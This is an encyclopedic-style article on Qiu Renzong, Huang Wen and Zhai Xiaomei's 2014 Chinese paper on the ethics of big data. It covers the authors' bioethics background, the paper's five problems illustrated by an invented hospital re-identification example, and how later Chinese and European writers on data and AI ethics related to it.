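# Qiu Renzong, Huang Wen and Zhai Xiaomei on the ethical problems of big data technology (2014)

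## The authors, the article and its setting

"大数据技术的伦理问题" (Ethical problems of big data technology) is a 2014 article by Qiu Renzong, Huang Wen and Zhai Xiaomei. According to the reference list in Chen's *The Practice of EU Big Data Ethics Governance* (2020), it appeared in the Chinese journal 科学与社会 (Science and Society), volume 4, issue 1, pages 36 to 48. It discusses the ethics of big data, a term that covers both data sets so large, varied and fast-growing that they need special methods to store and analyse, and the practice of drawing predictions from them. A later Chinese review summarises the article under five problems: digital identity (the body of data by which others recognise and judge a person online), privacy, access to data, security, and the digital divide between those who have digital technology and the skill to use it and those who do not.

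Qiu and Zhai came to big data from medical ethics. By 2014, Chinese bioethicists had spent decades arguing about consent, risk and fairness in hospitals and laboratories.

### The authors

Qiu Renzong, born around 1933, is a philosopher who made his career at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and one of the founders of bioethics in China. He was the first Chinese scientist to introduce Western bioethical concepts such as euthanasia and brain death to the country, according to *Ethics prize goes to Chinese scientist* (2010), a report on the news site SciDev.Net. In 1991 he wrote in the journal 医学与哲学 (Medicine and Philosophy) about the Cruzan case, an American legal dispute over removing a permanently unconscious woman's feeding tube. In 2001 he published an article on the ethical problems of new life technologies.

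In December 2009 UNESCO gave Qiu its Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science, a $10,000 award founded on Iran's initiative. He was the first winner from China. According to UN News' *UNESCO honour Chinese professor with award for ethics in science*, he had published more than 20 books and nearly 280 articles on ethical issues, and had drafted guidelines for researchers and policy-makers. Qiu told SciDev.Net at the time that developing countries need science and technology, but that if a country neglects the ethical, legal and social issues they raise, those issues harm people and can even hold back science itself. On this view, ethics partly serves the development of technology.

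Zhai Xiaomei is a bioethicist at Peking Union Medical College in Beijing, where Qiu chaired the academic committee of the Centre for Bioethics. The two wrote a textbook together, 生命伦理学导论 (Introduction to Bioethics), which Tsinghua University Press published in 2005 with Zhai as first author. Both later took part in a panel on research ethics, which Jia (2020) reported in *Research ethics*, along with life scientists working on genetics and monkey cloning and an artificial intelligence researcher, Zeng Yi.

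Huang Wen is the second of the article's three authors.

### Qiu's account of bioethics

Qiu explained his discipline to general readers in *生命伦理学* (Bioethics, 2004), a short piece for 求是 (Qiushi), the Communist Party's theoretical journal. He defined bioethics as the systematic study of the ethical side of the life sciences and health care, including decisions, actions, policies and laws. In his definition, the study uses the theories and methods of ethics and works across disciplines and cultures. He divided the field into five levels, from ethical theory through clinical practice, research and policy to culture. At the cultural level, the question is whether a principle proposed in one society holds in another.

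His history of the field begins with three shocks. Scientists who had urged the American government to build an atomic bomb, hoping to shorten the war, did not foresee the scale of the killing at Hiroshima or the genetic damage to survivors. The Nuremberg trials exposed doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners without their consent, for instance leaving them naked in the winter cold to observe the effects. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* showed what pesticides did to birds and fish after chemists had looked only at their low acute toxicity. In the first and third cases, well-meaning people introduced a technology without thinking through its later effects. This history probably helps explain his interest in big data, whose promoters were advertising uses that nobody had yet invented.

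Qiu described a method that starts from problems. He wrote that bioethics does not try to build a system, and that no single theory will solve every problem, any more than one cat can catch all the mice in the world. The first step is to identify the ethical problem and separate it from the technical one. For example, how to design a study that gives reliable results is a scientific question about what researchers can do, while whether they should obtain informed consent, the free agreement of a person who understands what will be done and why, is an ethical question.

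On his account, new technology produces such problems in two ways. Sometimes it creates a new question. If a genetic test shows that a young woman has an 85 per cent chance of breast or ovarian cancer, somebody has to decide whether to tell her and whether to recommend surgery now. Sometimes it reopens a question that had seemed settled. Doctors had no duty to go on treating a patient whose brain had died, because the body soon died too, but then ventilators made it possible to keep the body going. Both patterns fit data technology with little adjustment. A prediction about a person's health is the same kind of thing whether it comes from a gene or a purchase history, and cheap storage and searching reopened old questions about what others may know of us.

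Once the problem is clear, the bioethicist sets out arguments for and against each solution. Qiu's two tests were whether an action accords with ethical principles and whether its consequences bring harm or benefit. His principles were to respect people, avoid harming them, do them good and treat them justly. He rejected the popular kind of argument that something is acceptable because nobody can stop it. When some people defended human cloning this way, he replied that plenty of immoral things are hard to stop, which does not make them right.

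He returned to method in the essay 理解生命伦理学 (Understanding bioethics), published in the first issue of *应伦星空* (2015), the bulletin of the Academy's Centre for Applied Ethics. The essay is far more combative than the 2004 piece. Qiu complained that many Chinese textbooks of medical ethics contain almost no arguments, only slogans and admonitions, and he criticized colleagues who thought that China could advance in bioethics only if it "play[ed] the culture card" by quoting Confucius. He also warned against deducing answers from rules. His example was a set of African trials that compared a short course of the drug AZT with a placebo. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, called for comparison with the best existing treatment, so critics concluded that the trials were wrong. Qiu thought this ignored the fact that African AIDS patients had no treatment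 available. The example is more contested than he allowed, because critics feared that poor countries would end up with a lower standard of protection. Qiu voiced a similar fear a few pages later, when he warned that foreign partners might move projects to China that could not pass ethical review at home.

The case behind that warning involved Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to contain a precursor of vitamin A. In 2008 a researcher from Tufts University in the United States fed it to 72 primary-school children in Hunan province, 60 grams at lunch every day for 21 days, without informed consent from them or their guardians. These figures come from *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a study of research that foreign scientists carry out in China in breach of ethical standards. Greenpeace exposed the trial in 2012. Qiu focused less on the smuggled rice than on the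 Chinese ethics committee that had approved the project, apparently without considering that the subjects were children, that the food was genetically modified or that the partner was foreign. He argued that the researchers must have known that parents uneasy about modified food might refuse, and so deceived them.

Qiu saw here a wider habit of what he called "de-ethicising", in which committees work through checklists and aim to get a form signed, whether or not the subject has understood anything. The complaint applies equally to online services, where people click "I agree" under a text that hardly anybody reads.

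This essay appeared in 2015, a year after the big data article, so the article could not have followed it as a plan. But the essay quotes an editorial in which Qiu had described the same approach in 2014, for a special issue of *Asian Bioethics Review* on China. The approach is to start from ethical problems that affect people's health, well-being or basic rights, challenge the gaps in existing law and policy, and then argue for specific reforms. He hoped that Chinese bioethics as a whole would work this way.

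### Big data and secondary use

Chinese engineers of the time usually defined big data by a list of "Vs". Liu and Zhang (2014), for example, used four in *大数据技术研究综述* (a review of big data technology). The usual ones are volume, variety and velocity, with value or veracity as the fourth depending on the author. A definition by purpose is more useful for ethics. *Big data, big responsibilities*, an article on internet policy, describes the collection and aggregation of large quantities of data about people, things and their interactions, which analysts then search for patterns to infer new information or predict behaviour. The inference causes trouble because it can reveal things people never disclosed. A shop can work out from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, for instance, when she may have told nobody.

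Most of this material was not gathered for research. In *大数据研究的科学价值* (The scientific value of big data research), the computer scientist Li Guojie (2012) cited an estimate by the market research firm IDC that the world created or copied 1.8 zettabytes (1.8 trillion gigabytes) of data in 2011, 75 per cent of it from individuals. Laboratories also produced a great deal. Electron microscope images of one cubic millimetre of brain, for example, fill more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes). But Li attributed the recent surge mainly to daily life, and above all to the services of internet companies.

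This is why secondary use matters, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which somebody collected them. Suppose a man with a fever types his symptoms into a search engine to find out whether he should see a doctor. The company needs his words to answer him, but they remain on its servers afterwards. Health officials could count thousands of such searches to follow an influenza outbreak, and an advertiser could use the same record to sell him medicine. McCredie (2015), in *Taming Big Data*, a column in an Australian medical magazine, pointed out that people searching for data forget that their search terms are data too, which corporations and governments can use to monitor anything from shopping to political movements. Such records are also bought and sold. Martin (2015), in *Ethical Issues in the Big Data Industry*, traced the industry's ethical problems to the resale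 of consumers' data on a secondary market, where the buyer has no dealings with the person described.

Medical researchers had met the same difficulty in another form. A patient gives blood for one study, the laboratory freezes what is left, and years later another team wants to sequence the DNA in it. The researchers must then decide whether the first consent covers the second study and, if it doesn't, whether somebody must find the patient and ask again. Zhai worked on a closely related question in the same year as the big data article. *Following the giant's paces*, which she wrote with Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), examines the governance of biological samples and genetic data in China, where the Beijing Genomics Institute was analysing enormous quantities of both from all over the world. Samples and data were already becoming hard to separate in genetics, so a bioethicist writing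 about one could hardly avoid the other.

Bioethics does not fit big data perfectly. A researcher can describe a clinical trial's procedure before asking for consent, but a company that stores search records may not know how it will use them in five years. The Chinese health ministry's 2007 measures on ethical review, on which Qiu relied in the Golden Rice case, applied to biomedical research on human beings, so an internet firm analysing its own customers did not need a review committee's approval under them. Tao and Wang (2024) argue in *The Opportunities and Challenges of Bioethics Research* that big data has widened the scope of bioethics from the good of the individual to the public good. Still, few other disciplines in China in 2014 had a well-developed practice of asking who bears the risk of a technology, who gains from it and whether the people affected were consulted.

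### The years 2012 to 2014

In March 2012 the Obama administration announced a $200 million Big Data Research and Development Initiative. Chinese scientists noticed at once, and Li Guojie and Cheng Xueqi (2012), in *大数据研究* (Big data research), ranked it with the American "information superhighway" plan of 1993 and repeated the description of big data as the new oil of the future. Li expected the scale of a country's data, and its ability to use them, to become part of national power. Governments elsewhere had other reasons for interest too. Prabhu, in *Big Data*, an essay from the Norwegian Board of Technology, mentions the United Nations' Global Pulse laboratories, which explored humanitarian uses.

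By early 2014, discussion of big data had spread well beyond computing. Li Jianhui (2015) recorded in *Big Research Data and Data Science* that more than 400 people attended the first Scientific Data Conference in Beijing that February. The international relations scholar Cai Cuihong (2014) wrote about data sovereignty and warned of a new "data divide" between countries. The article lists a similar concern, about inequality between individuals and between regions, among its five problems.

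Criticism of big data began almost as early as the enthusiasm. boyd and Crawford (2012), both then at Microsoft Research, published *Critical Questions for Big Data* in May, two months after the American announcement. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier's *Big Data*, published in Chinese in 2013, was largely a celebration, but it also argued that much of the value of data lies in secondary uses, so asking for consent when data are collected protects people poorly. Mayer-Schönberger's earlier book *Delete*, on the virtue of forgetting, came out in Chinese the same year, with "the age of big data" in its subtitle.

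Chinese scholars had written little on the ethics of big data by then, judging from the works Chen cites. The article by Qiu, Huang and Zhai is the earliest of the Chinese journal articles on big data in Chen's bibliography; the others date from later in 2014 or the next two years. Earlier articles that Chen doesn't cite may well exist, but this one is clearly among the early ones.

The closest thing to a handbook in English was Kord Davis and Doug Patterson's *Ethics of Big Data* (2012), a short book for businesses. Davis and Patterson organised it around four topics: identity, privacy, ownership and reputation. Identity concerned how a person's online life relates to their offline one, and privacy concerned who should control access to data. Ownership covered who holds rights over data and whether those rights can be transferred, and reputation covered how to tell which data to trust. Identity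 and privacy also appear in the later review's summary of the Chinese article, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, since anyone writing on the subject in those years would have needed both. The summary lists access, security and the digital divide instead of ownership and reputation. Access and the digital divide concern how a society distributes a technology's benefits, a question that Qiu's principle of justice covers and that writers advising companies had less reason to address.

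## The five problems the article raises

The text of the article is hard to find, and the main evidence of its contents is one sentence in the 2020 review by Chen. The five headings come from that sentence, in which Chen also writes that Qiu focused on digital identity. Chen does not report any arguments, examples or remedies from the article. Other writers' explanations of the same problems help to show what the headings refer to, but they are not evidence of what Qiu, Huang and Zhai thought.

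In that sentence, Chen mentions neither informed consent nor data ownership. Qiu wrote so much about consent elsewhere that the article probably covers it. Privacy is the obvious heading for it, but there are others. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of the European Union, sorted the ethical problems of big data into ten issues in a 2016 inquiry, which is the subject of most of Chen's review. The Committee put the loss of informed consent under "awareness", because people who set up a digital identity hand over data without noticing, and it listed ownership as a separate issue. Qiu and his colleagues might have put ownership under access, or left it out.

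An invented example, not taken from the article, makes it easier to tell the five problems apart. A hospital gives 10,000 patient records to a company that makes a health app. The hospital has deleted the names but left each patient's date of birth, sex and diagnoses, because the company wants to use them to predict illness. Suppose that the birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. There are then 80 × 365 = 29,200 possible dates and, with two sexes, 58,400 combinations. Each of the other 9,999 patients has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a given patient's combination, so the chance that none of them shares it is (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or about 84 per cent. About 8,400 patients would therefore be the only person in the file with their birth date and sex. Real birth dates are less evenly spread, which lowers the figure somewhat.

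### Digital identity

Chen reports that the Committee was worried about digital identity because we increasingly look at someone's data before we deal with them and then interpret what they do in light of it, which can lead to discrimination. In the example, the company might add the hospital's diagnoses to its users' profiles. An insurer or employer who bought the profile of a woman who had depression five years ago could then think of her as a depressive before meeting her.

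The profile can also be wrong. Suppose that the company has 100,000 users, 2,000 of whom are patients of the hospital, and that it matches users to records by birth date and sex alone. A user who has never been a patient there still has a 16 per cent chance of sharing both with at least one patient. About 15,400 of the other 98,000 users will therefore match a record too, and a careless company would attach somebody else's illness to more than seven people for every real patient among its users. These people have not lost privacy in the ordinary sense, since nobody has learned a secret about them, but they have been given a false identity and may never find out why the app treats them as ill.

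In *数字时代的身份构建及其法律保障* (The construction of identity in the digital age and its legal protection), the legal scholar Lu Qing (2021) argues that the law on personal information protects a person's freedom to build an identity in their relations with others, and the integrity of that identity, rather than the information itself. On Lu's account, the older rights to one's name, likeness, reputation and privacy don't fully cover this. If a company uses a false diagnosis to set a user's price but shares it with nobody, it is hard to see how the company has damaged the user's reputation.

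True data can also cause trouble if they last too long. *Research on the Ubiquitous Form of Digital Identity and Its Ethical Risk Governance*, a study from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists society's loss of the ability to forget and people's weaker sense of who they are among the risks of digital identity. The Committee added that services tailored to people's past searches and purchases narrow what they see. A patient who recovered years ago might still receive articles and advertisements for the sick.

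### Privacy

The Committee defined privacy as people's right not to have others use their personal information without permission, and regarded it as covering the other nine issues on its list. By this definition, the hospital has violated its patients' privacy if it did not ask their permission, even if the company never identifies anyone. The hospital would probably reply that it had removed the names.

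This reply fails because of re-identification, which means identifying the person a record describes even though the record no longer contains names or other direct identifiers. A colleague who remembers a patient's birthday and the week she was in hospital has an 84 per cent chance of finding exactly one matching record, and can then read her diagnoses. The company can identify patients more easily because it probably asked users for their birth date and sex when they signed up. If the app records location, the company also knows whose phone spent three nights in the hospital, and can use this information to rule out most false matches.

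A patient who is unique in the file may still not be identifiable. A stranger who has the file and a list of a city's one million inhabitants will find about 17 people for each combination of birth date and sex, and won't know which of them was the patient. But if the file also shows which of 20 equally large districts a patient lives in, the number of combinations rises to 1,168,000, more than the city has people. In *New requirements and key points for review*, an article on Chinese research ethics rules, Chen Lu, He Yan and colleagues (2024) list the many dimensions of modern data sets and steadily improving techniques among the obstacles to true anonymity.

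The hospital could make the data coarser. If it gave only the month of birth, there would be 1,920 combinations and about 55 patients would still be unique. If it gave only the year, there would be 160 combinations with about 62 patients in each, and almost certainly nobody would be unique. This protects individual patients, but it limits research, since a study of newborn babies is useless if it records their age in years. Coarser data also doesn't protect groups. Chen Lu and colleagues warn that researchers who combine data sets may single out a community and expose it to stigma. If the hospital's file showed that one neighbourhood had a high rate of hepatitis, people there might suffer for it even if they had never been patients.

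A patient who objects afterwards can do little. Chen notes that when users ask a service to delete their data, this does not remove copies that the service has already sold or processed in bulk. Wang (2019), a legal scholar at Xi'an Jiaotong University, finds that individuals are losing control over their personal data and that traditional privacy protections may fail.

### Access

Access concerns who can obtain data or benefit from them, and on what terms. The company got the records through a deal with the hospital. A university researcher who wants to check the app's predictions may get none of them, and a patient may find it harder to see her own record than the company does. If the deal is exclusive, patients elsewhere may have to pay a high price for a tool built from records that cost the company very little.

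Access to data conflicts to some extent with privacy. For example, ten thousand medical records might show that a common drug damages the kidneys of older women. If a hospital let no one study the records, it would protect these women from gossip, but they would keep taking the drug.

It is hard to establish who owns the data. The Committee found that the person who supplied the original data, the company that collected them and the company that analysed them could each claim the processed result, and Chen saw no practical solution in law or policy. The same difficulty arises in the hospital example, where the patient supplied the symptoms, a doctor turned them into a diagnosis, and the company calculated a risk score from it. Even a clear answer would leave other questions unresolved. If patients owned their records, they could sell them, and the poorest would have the most reason to. If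 the hospital owned them, somebody would still have to decide whether the university researcher could use them.

Rules about how data are used therefore seem more promising than legal ownership. The Committee proposed such rules for a European database of health records. Patients receiving publicly funded treatment would say whether they agreed to take part. Researchers would apply for data, explaining who they were, why they needed them, how they would use them and what results they expected. Successful applicants would receive anonymised and coarsened records, and patients could look up and manage their own.

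Chen Lu and colleagues observe that people whose data go into a study may gain little from it, because most of the benefit goes to society. They cite international guidelines from 2016 that require an institution storing health data to specify in advance how it will share the benefits and whether it will report findings to the people concerned. If the hospital followed them, it would have to decide before the transfer, for instance, whether its patients would get the app free.

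### Security

Security means keeping data intact, available, and away from people who have no right to them. A hospital can respect privacy by asking every patient for permission and still fail at security if a thief steals the file. Transferring the file to the company gives a thief a second place to attack, and every analyst who copies it to a laptop adds another. After a leak, patients can change their passwords but not their birth dates or medical histories. An intruder who alters records can even cause physical harm if a doctor prescribes a drug based on a false entry.

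Similar fears came up when the Committee interviewed 16 people from data protection agencies, companies, consumer associations, universities and European institutions about its health database. Most thought the database would greatly help medicine but was not yet feasible, mainly because they doubted that anyone could anonymise such sensitive data and keep them secure. Chen adds that researchers who receive records may keep them on their own computers indefinitely and later use them, deliberately or not, for another purpose.

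Chen's remedy is continuing review. People who received data would have to explain regularly how they were using it and apply again if their plans changed. They would be fully responsible for any misuse and could never apply again after it. No penalty can undo a leak, however, and although a university team that needs data for its next project would take the threat of a ban seriously, a company that already has what it wanted might not.

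### The digital divide

In discussing the digital divide, the Committee had in mind both people who cannot get online services because they lack the skills and people who use them without understanding how they work. It gave the example of older people looking for jobs.

In the hospital's case, patients in their seventies probably supply a large share of the diagnoses because they are ill more often. The app helps only people who own a smartphone and can follow its instructions, so many older patients risk having their records exposed while younger people benefit. People who live far from any hospital seldom appear in the records, so the app's predictions will probably fit them badly. A legal right to use the app would solve neither problem, which is a reason to treat the digital divide separately from access.

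The Committee proposed education for every age group, from school lessons on how organisations collect data to community classes for the elderly. According to Chen, the interviewees consistently supported this and wanted it as soon as possible. Perhaps it was easy to support because it demands so little of companies. It does not help patients whose hospitals give away their records without telling them.

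The divide also weakens remedies for the other problems. The Committee proposed a European website where citizens could register, see which organisations held their data and opt out. People without the skill to use it would gain no control over their data.

### Consent and its effect on other people

Asking patients for consent first would address many of these complaints. But Chen examined 470 publications that used social media data and found that only one directly mentioned ethical issues. The researchers had not obtained the users' informed consent.

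Chen Lu and colleagues discuss several kinds of consent for records whose later uses nobody can yet name:

- Under broad consent, a patient agrees to a range of future research and in effect relies on the institution's oversight in place of her own control.
- Under an opt-out rule, the hospital uses her data unless she objects. This is acceptable only if she knows about the procedure, has enough information and can really refuse.
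- Tiered consent offers a list of uses to choose from, so that she could allow university research, say, and refuse companies.
- Dynamic consent lets her change her choices over time.

Broad consent can cause serious problems. In 1990, researchers at Arizona State University obtained it from members of the Havasupai, a Native American people, when they took blood for genetic research on diabetes. They later used the leftover blood to study the tribe's geographical origins and mental illness among its members. The findings about origins contradicted Havasupai beliefs, and members of the tribe said they had agreed only to research on diabetes.

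More specific consent forms might have prevented that dispute, but they would not answer an objection in *Personal Decision and Informed Consent in the Age of Big Data* (2017), a paper from Hong Kong Baptist University. It argues that consent once concerned mainly the person giving it, but big data connects people so closely that consent now affects others too and so carries a new moral responsibility. In the example, if 9,000 of the 10,000 patients agree to the transfer and 1,000 refuse, the company can learn from the 9,000 which habits go with heart disease, and then estimate the risk of anyone who refused but uses the app. Consent can also make another patient identifiable. If two men in the file share a birth date and one of them publishes his record, anyone who knows the other's birth date can tell which record is his.

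It is less clear how much responsibility this puts on each patient. One record among 9,000 hardly changes the company's predictions, so it would be odd to blame any single patient for them. Blame is easier to justify when someone hands over a DNA sample, which reveals a good deal about their siblings, or belongs to a community as small as the Havasupai. Refusing also affects others, because predictions become less accurate for people who resemble those who refused. Medical research has always produced knowledge about people who took no part in it. Studies of smokers showed that other smokers were in danger too, and few people would say that the participants wronged them.

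The hospital should still ask for the patient's consent despite this objection, because the record is about her and she may have her own reasons to refuse. But her consent can't authorise the company to use its predictions against other people. Somebody has to judge that use separately, and an ethics committee that consults the people affected is better placed to judge it than a patient reading a consent form.

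### Chinese rules on consent today

China had no comprehensive law on personal information when the article appeared, and Chen was still calling for one in 2020. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect that November. Under the law, consent must be voluntary, explicit and informed, and people can withdraw it. An organisation that relies on consent must ask again if its purpose changes. It also needs separate consent to handle sensitive information, such as health records, or to pass personal information to another organisation. But consent is only one of several legal grounds for handling personal information, and an organisation can do without it in situations such as a public health emergency.

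Medical research has further rules. In 2023 the National Health Commission, two ministries and the state administration for traditional Chinese medicine issued measures on the ethical review of life science and medical research involving humans. Chen Lu and colleagues explain that consent forms must now state how researchers will use the data, whether they will share it or put it to secondary use, and how they will keep it confidential. Article 28 covers hospitals that supply data to companies for research. The hospital must understand the whole study, put it through ethical and follow-up review, specify the permitted uses in an agreement, and supervise what happens to the data when the study ends.

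Article 32 allows some studies, including studies of anonymised data, to skip ethical review if they cause no bodily harm and involve no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. The hospital in the example could not use this exemption, since the company has a commercial interest and diagnoses are sensitive. The Personal Information Protection Law also counts information as anonymised only if nobody can identify a person from it or reverse the process. The hospital's file doesn't meet that definition, because 84 per cent of the patients in it have a unique combination of birth date and sex.

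Neither set of consent rules directly addresses how one patient's decision affects others. Chen Lu and colleagues recommend that researchers and ethics committees consider the risks to whole communities and seek their views while researchers are still designing the study.

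## How later Chinese writers have used the article

Citations of the article are easy to check in a reference list, but a later writer can cite it without using its argument. A discussion of privacy or the digital divide is very weak evidence that a writer has read the article, since anyone writing about big data after 2014 would eventually have come to privacy.

The one certain citation is in Chen's 2020 review in the journal *Library and Information Service*. Other writers probably cite the article too, but for several works that resemble it, there is little or no evidence of a link.

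### Chen's one sentence

Chen cites the article in a survey of how scholars have described the ethical problems of big data, but doesn't use its argument. The survey begins with Davis and Patterson's handbook and other Western work, then turns to three Chinese articles, including this one. Chen then reviews what scholars have written about the causes of these problems and about remedies, without mentioning Qiu. Chen doesn't return to the five headings when drawing lessons for China either. The four lessons all come from European experience, and are to define individuals' rights over data, attend to the needs of different groups, teach digital skills and keep reviewing the people who use data.

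Chen may not have relied on the full text of Qiu's article. The next sentence in the survey, on an article by An Baoyang, repeats An's published abstract almost word for word, with the same four problems in the same order. If Chen treated Qiu's article the same way, the five headings come from its abstract. They would then be a good record of what the authors considered their main points, but would show little about the rest of the article.

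### The European list of ten issues

The European Economic and Social Committee identified its ten issues by following a person's life from before birth to death and noting the ethical problems that data cause. Four of its headings resemble headings in Chen's summary of the 2014 article.

| European issue | What it concerns | Similar heading in the 2014 article |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | People give away data without noticing | None |
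| Control | Deleting data does not affect copies already sold or processed | None |
| Trust | People do not yet trust computer systems, so services rely on technical safeguards | None |
| Ownership | Users, collectors and analysts can all claim processed data | None |
| Surveillance and security | Data make it easy to track people or infer where they are | Data security |
| Digital identity | Others judge people by their data | Digital identity |
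| Tailored reality | Personalised services narrow what people see | None |
| De-anonymisation | Analysts can identify people by combining data sets | None |
| Digital divide | Some people lack the skills to use online services or understand them | Digital divide |
| Privacy | Others use personal information without permission | Personal privacy |

The match on security may be in name only. The Committee was mainly thinking of surveillance, whereas "data security" usually means protecting data from theft and accidents. An employer could therefore have excellent data security while tracking staff through their phones.

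The European list is more detailed than the Chinese one, but not necessarily much broader. Awareness, control and de-anonymisation all concern how people lose their privacy, so Qiu and his colleagues could have discussed them under that heading. Tailored reality results from the profile a company keeps of a customer, which is close to digital identity. Trust and ownership are harder to match to a Chinese heading. The Committee's list lacks the Chinese heading of access, although the health database it proposed included rules on which researchers could obtain records.

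Chen regards the European list as more comprehensive than summaries others had built from individual cases. Its finer divisions are useful in practice. If a company deletes a customer's data on request but has already sold copies, "control" describes the fault more exactly than "privacy" does, and a rule about tracing copies would address it. But the Committee also held that privacy, one of the ten issues on the list, covers the other nine, which doesn't fit every case. An older man who can't fill in an online job application has a problem even though nobody has used his information without permission.

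### Chen's criticism of earlier work

Chen surveys the literature and makes three complaints about it. Most studies only summarise the ethical problems in general terms. They ignore that the parties who produce, collect and use data see those problems differently. Most of the proposed remedies either appeal for better behaviour or deal with harm only after it has happened. Chen is criticising the field as a whole and does not single out Qiu.

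The other Chinese works in Chen's survey make the first complaint plausible. Lu Weihua traced the ethical problems to five conflicts in 2014, and Wang Xiaoyang traced them to four causes in 2015. Xue Fu and Chen Hongbing found new threats to privacy in data mining, prediction and more thorough surveillance. Each of these writers drew up a new list, and nothing in the survey suggests that any of them tested or extended an earlier one. Judging by the survey, the 2014 article is another such list.

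The second complaint fits the article less well. Access and the digital divide both concern differences between groups, so Qiu, Huang and Zhai, who used them as headings, had presumably noticed that big data affects people differently. But Chen wants more than this. The Committee interviewed people in different positions and found that they disagreed about remedies. One proposal was a European certificate for companies that handle data ethically. Another was a voluntary public statement in which an organisation would explain how it collects, uses or sells data and how it encrypts and anonymises them. Data experts feared that the certificate would burden companies, but the only company manager interviewed disagreed and thought it was a good way to show users what the firm did with their data. This was only one manager's view, but philosophers working from principles alone would probably not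 have predicted it.

Chen's other evidence on this point is weaker. In one British survey, 46 per cent of adults felt harmed by large companies' collection of data. In another, 60 per cent were satisfied with the amount of personal information they shared with companies, and 47 per cent thought exchanging personal data was essential to modern society. Chen reads these figures as a conflict in people's attitudes, but the difference may be partly due to who asked the questions. Judging by Chen's reference list, the first figure comes from Big Brother Watch, which campaigns for privacy, and the others from the Direct Marketing Association, a trade body.

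The third complaint is that the 2014 article merely appeals for better behaviour. Chen reports no remedies from the article, so the complaint is neither proved nor refuted. Qiu attacked textbooks full of slogans and would have disliked an article that only made such appeals. The European measures Chen preferred were still proposals and had not been tested.

Chen also gives some reason to doubt that any of this literature had reached the people who handle data. Only one of the 470 social media studies in the sample (0.2 per cent) directly mentioned ethics. Chen compares this with an American finding by Michael Zimmer that 4 per cent of studies using Twitter data did so. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Zimmer also counted studies that discussed related matters of research design.

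### An's article of 2015

The third Chinese article in that part of Chen's survey is An's *The governance of network ethics in Big Data Times* (May 2015). An discusses four problems (information alienation, data rights, privacy and the digital divide) and proposes ethical principles for an orderly information society. "Alienation" is a term from Marxist philosophy for people coming to be dominated by things they have made. Privacy and the digital divide are also among Qiu's headings, and data rights may overlap with another, access.

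The journal received An's manuscript on 17 September 2014, after the article by Qiu, Huang and Zhai had appeared in the first issue of that year's volume of *Science and Society*, so the article could have influenced An. The wording is also similar. An describes the subject as ethical failures in the application, innovation and development of big data technology, and Chen's account of Qiu's article names the same three activities in a different order. If Chen was following Qiu's abstract, An's abstract may echo it.

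This is only a hint, however. Innovation, development and application are stock words in Chinese science policy, and An was writing for a journal on that subject, 科学学研究 (Studies in Science of Science). An's emphasis on alienation also differs from anything in the five headings. An may well have known the earlier article, but the similar subject matter does not show that An took an argument from it.

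### Later work on digital identity and data ethics

If Chen is right that Qiu focused on digital identity, the article may have influenced later Chinese work on that subject. In *Research on the Ubiquitous Form of Digital Identity* (2023), Zhang and Yang Li group the ethical problems of digital identity under identity, privacy, freedom and justice.

The English word "identity" translates two different Chinese terms here. The term for digital identity uses 身份 (shenfen), which means who someone is in the eyes of others, as on an identity card. The first of the four problems is 认同 (rentong), a person's sense of who they are and where they belong. Zhang worries that the first kind of identity weakens the second. He includes the "privacy paradox" under privacy. This is the common observation that people who say they value privacy give it away for small conveniences. He places biased data and unfair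 algorithms under justice.

Zhang's scheme is quite different from the five headings. Zhang makes digital identity the subject of the whole article and treats privacy as one of its problems, while Chen's summary of Qiu lists the two at the same level. Access and security are not among Zhang's four headings. "Digital identity" was also a common phrase by 2023, so using it does not show that a writer had read Qiu.

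Zhang calls for better technology, laws that balance rights and duties, and self-restraint by everyone involved. The call for self-restraint is the kind of appeal Chen had criticised three years earlier.

In *Multidisciplinary Intersection and Multi-Scenario Embedding*, Zhang, Li and Pei (2025) review Chinese and foreign research on data ethics and find related weaknesses. They report that many disciplines now contribute to the research and that work on data governance covers many settings, but that the research could be more systematic and better coordinated. They recommend connecting studies of how people handle data with arguments about how they should. They also want disciplines to work together, and researchers to look beyond single settings to the wider system in which data circulate.

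The first recommendation resembles Chen's complaint that writers on ethics had not considered how different parties see the problems. It also suggests why an early article could be followed by many others on the same subject but have little traceable influence on them. If philosophers, lawyers and information scientists work separately, each group can identify privacy and the digital divide as problems without consulting the others.

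### Artificial intelligence

There is only poor evidence that the 2014 article influenced Chinese writing on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), though it would be reasonable to guess that it did, because developers train most modern AI systems on large collections of data.

Chen connects the two subjects at the start of the review, writing that AI depends on data and so inherits problems of consent, ownership and privacy, which it may make worse. But Chen takes this point from a 2018 article in *Science* by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, philosophers at Oxford, and mentions Qiu only in connection with big data.

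*Ethical Challenge Brought by Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (Zhou, 2018) is a better test of whether Chinese writers on AI drew on earlier Chinese work about data. Zhou Tao, a data scientist at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, discusses the ethics of big data and AI together because the two technologies have developed together. His 25 references include neither Qiu, Huang and Zhai nor any other Chinese article on ethics. He cites the European Committee's report, an American government report and a British parliamentary report on AI, and two books by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, one of which he helped translate into Chinese. Zhou left privacy for the second part of the article, where a reference to Qiu would fit more naturally, so he may still have known the 2014 article.

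Zhou's argument also starts from different problems. The first is that an algorithm can discriminate even when every record it uses is accurate. Suppose women hold only one in ten of the best-paid jobs in a recruitment site's data. An algorithm trained on these data will treat being female as a sign that a person is unsuited to such jobs and show women fewer advertisements for them. Fewer women will then apply, so the next data set will be even more lopsided. Zhou cites research in which Google's advertising system showed high-paying jobs to men far more often than to women with the same education and experience.

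In this case, a woman may have a correct profile and excellent qualifications and still lose out because of what happened to other women, so correcting her record would not help her. The usual worry about digital identity is that somebody will judge her by facts or errors in her own profile.

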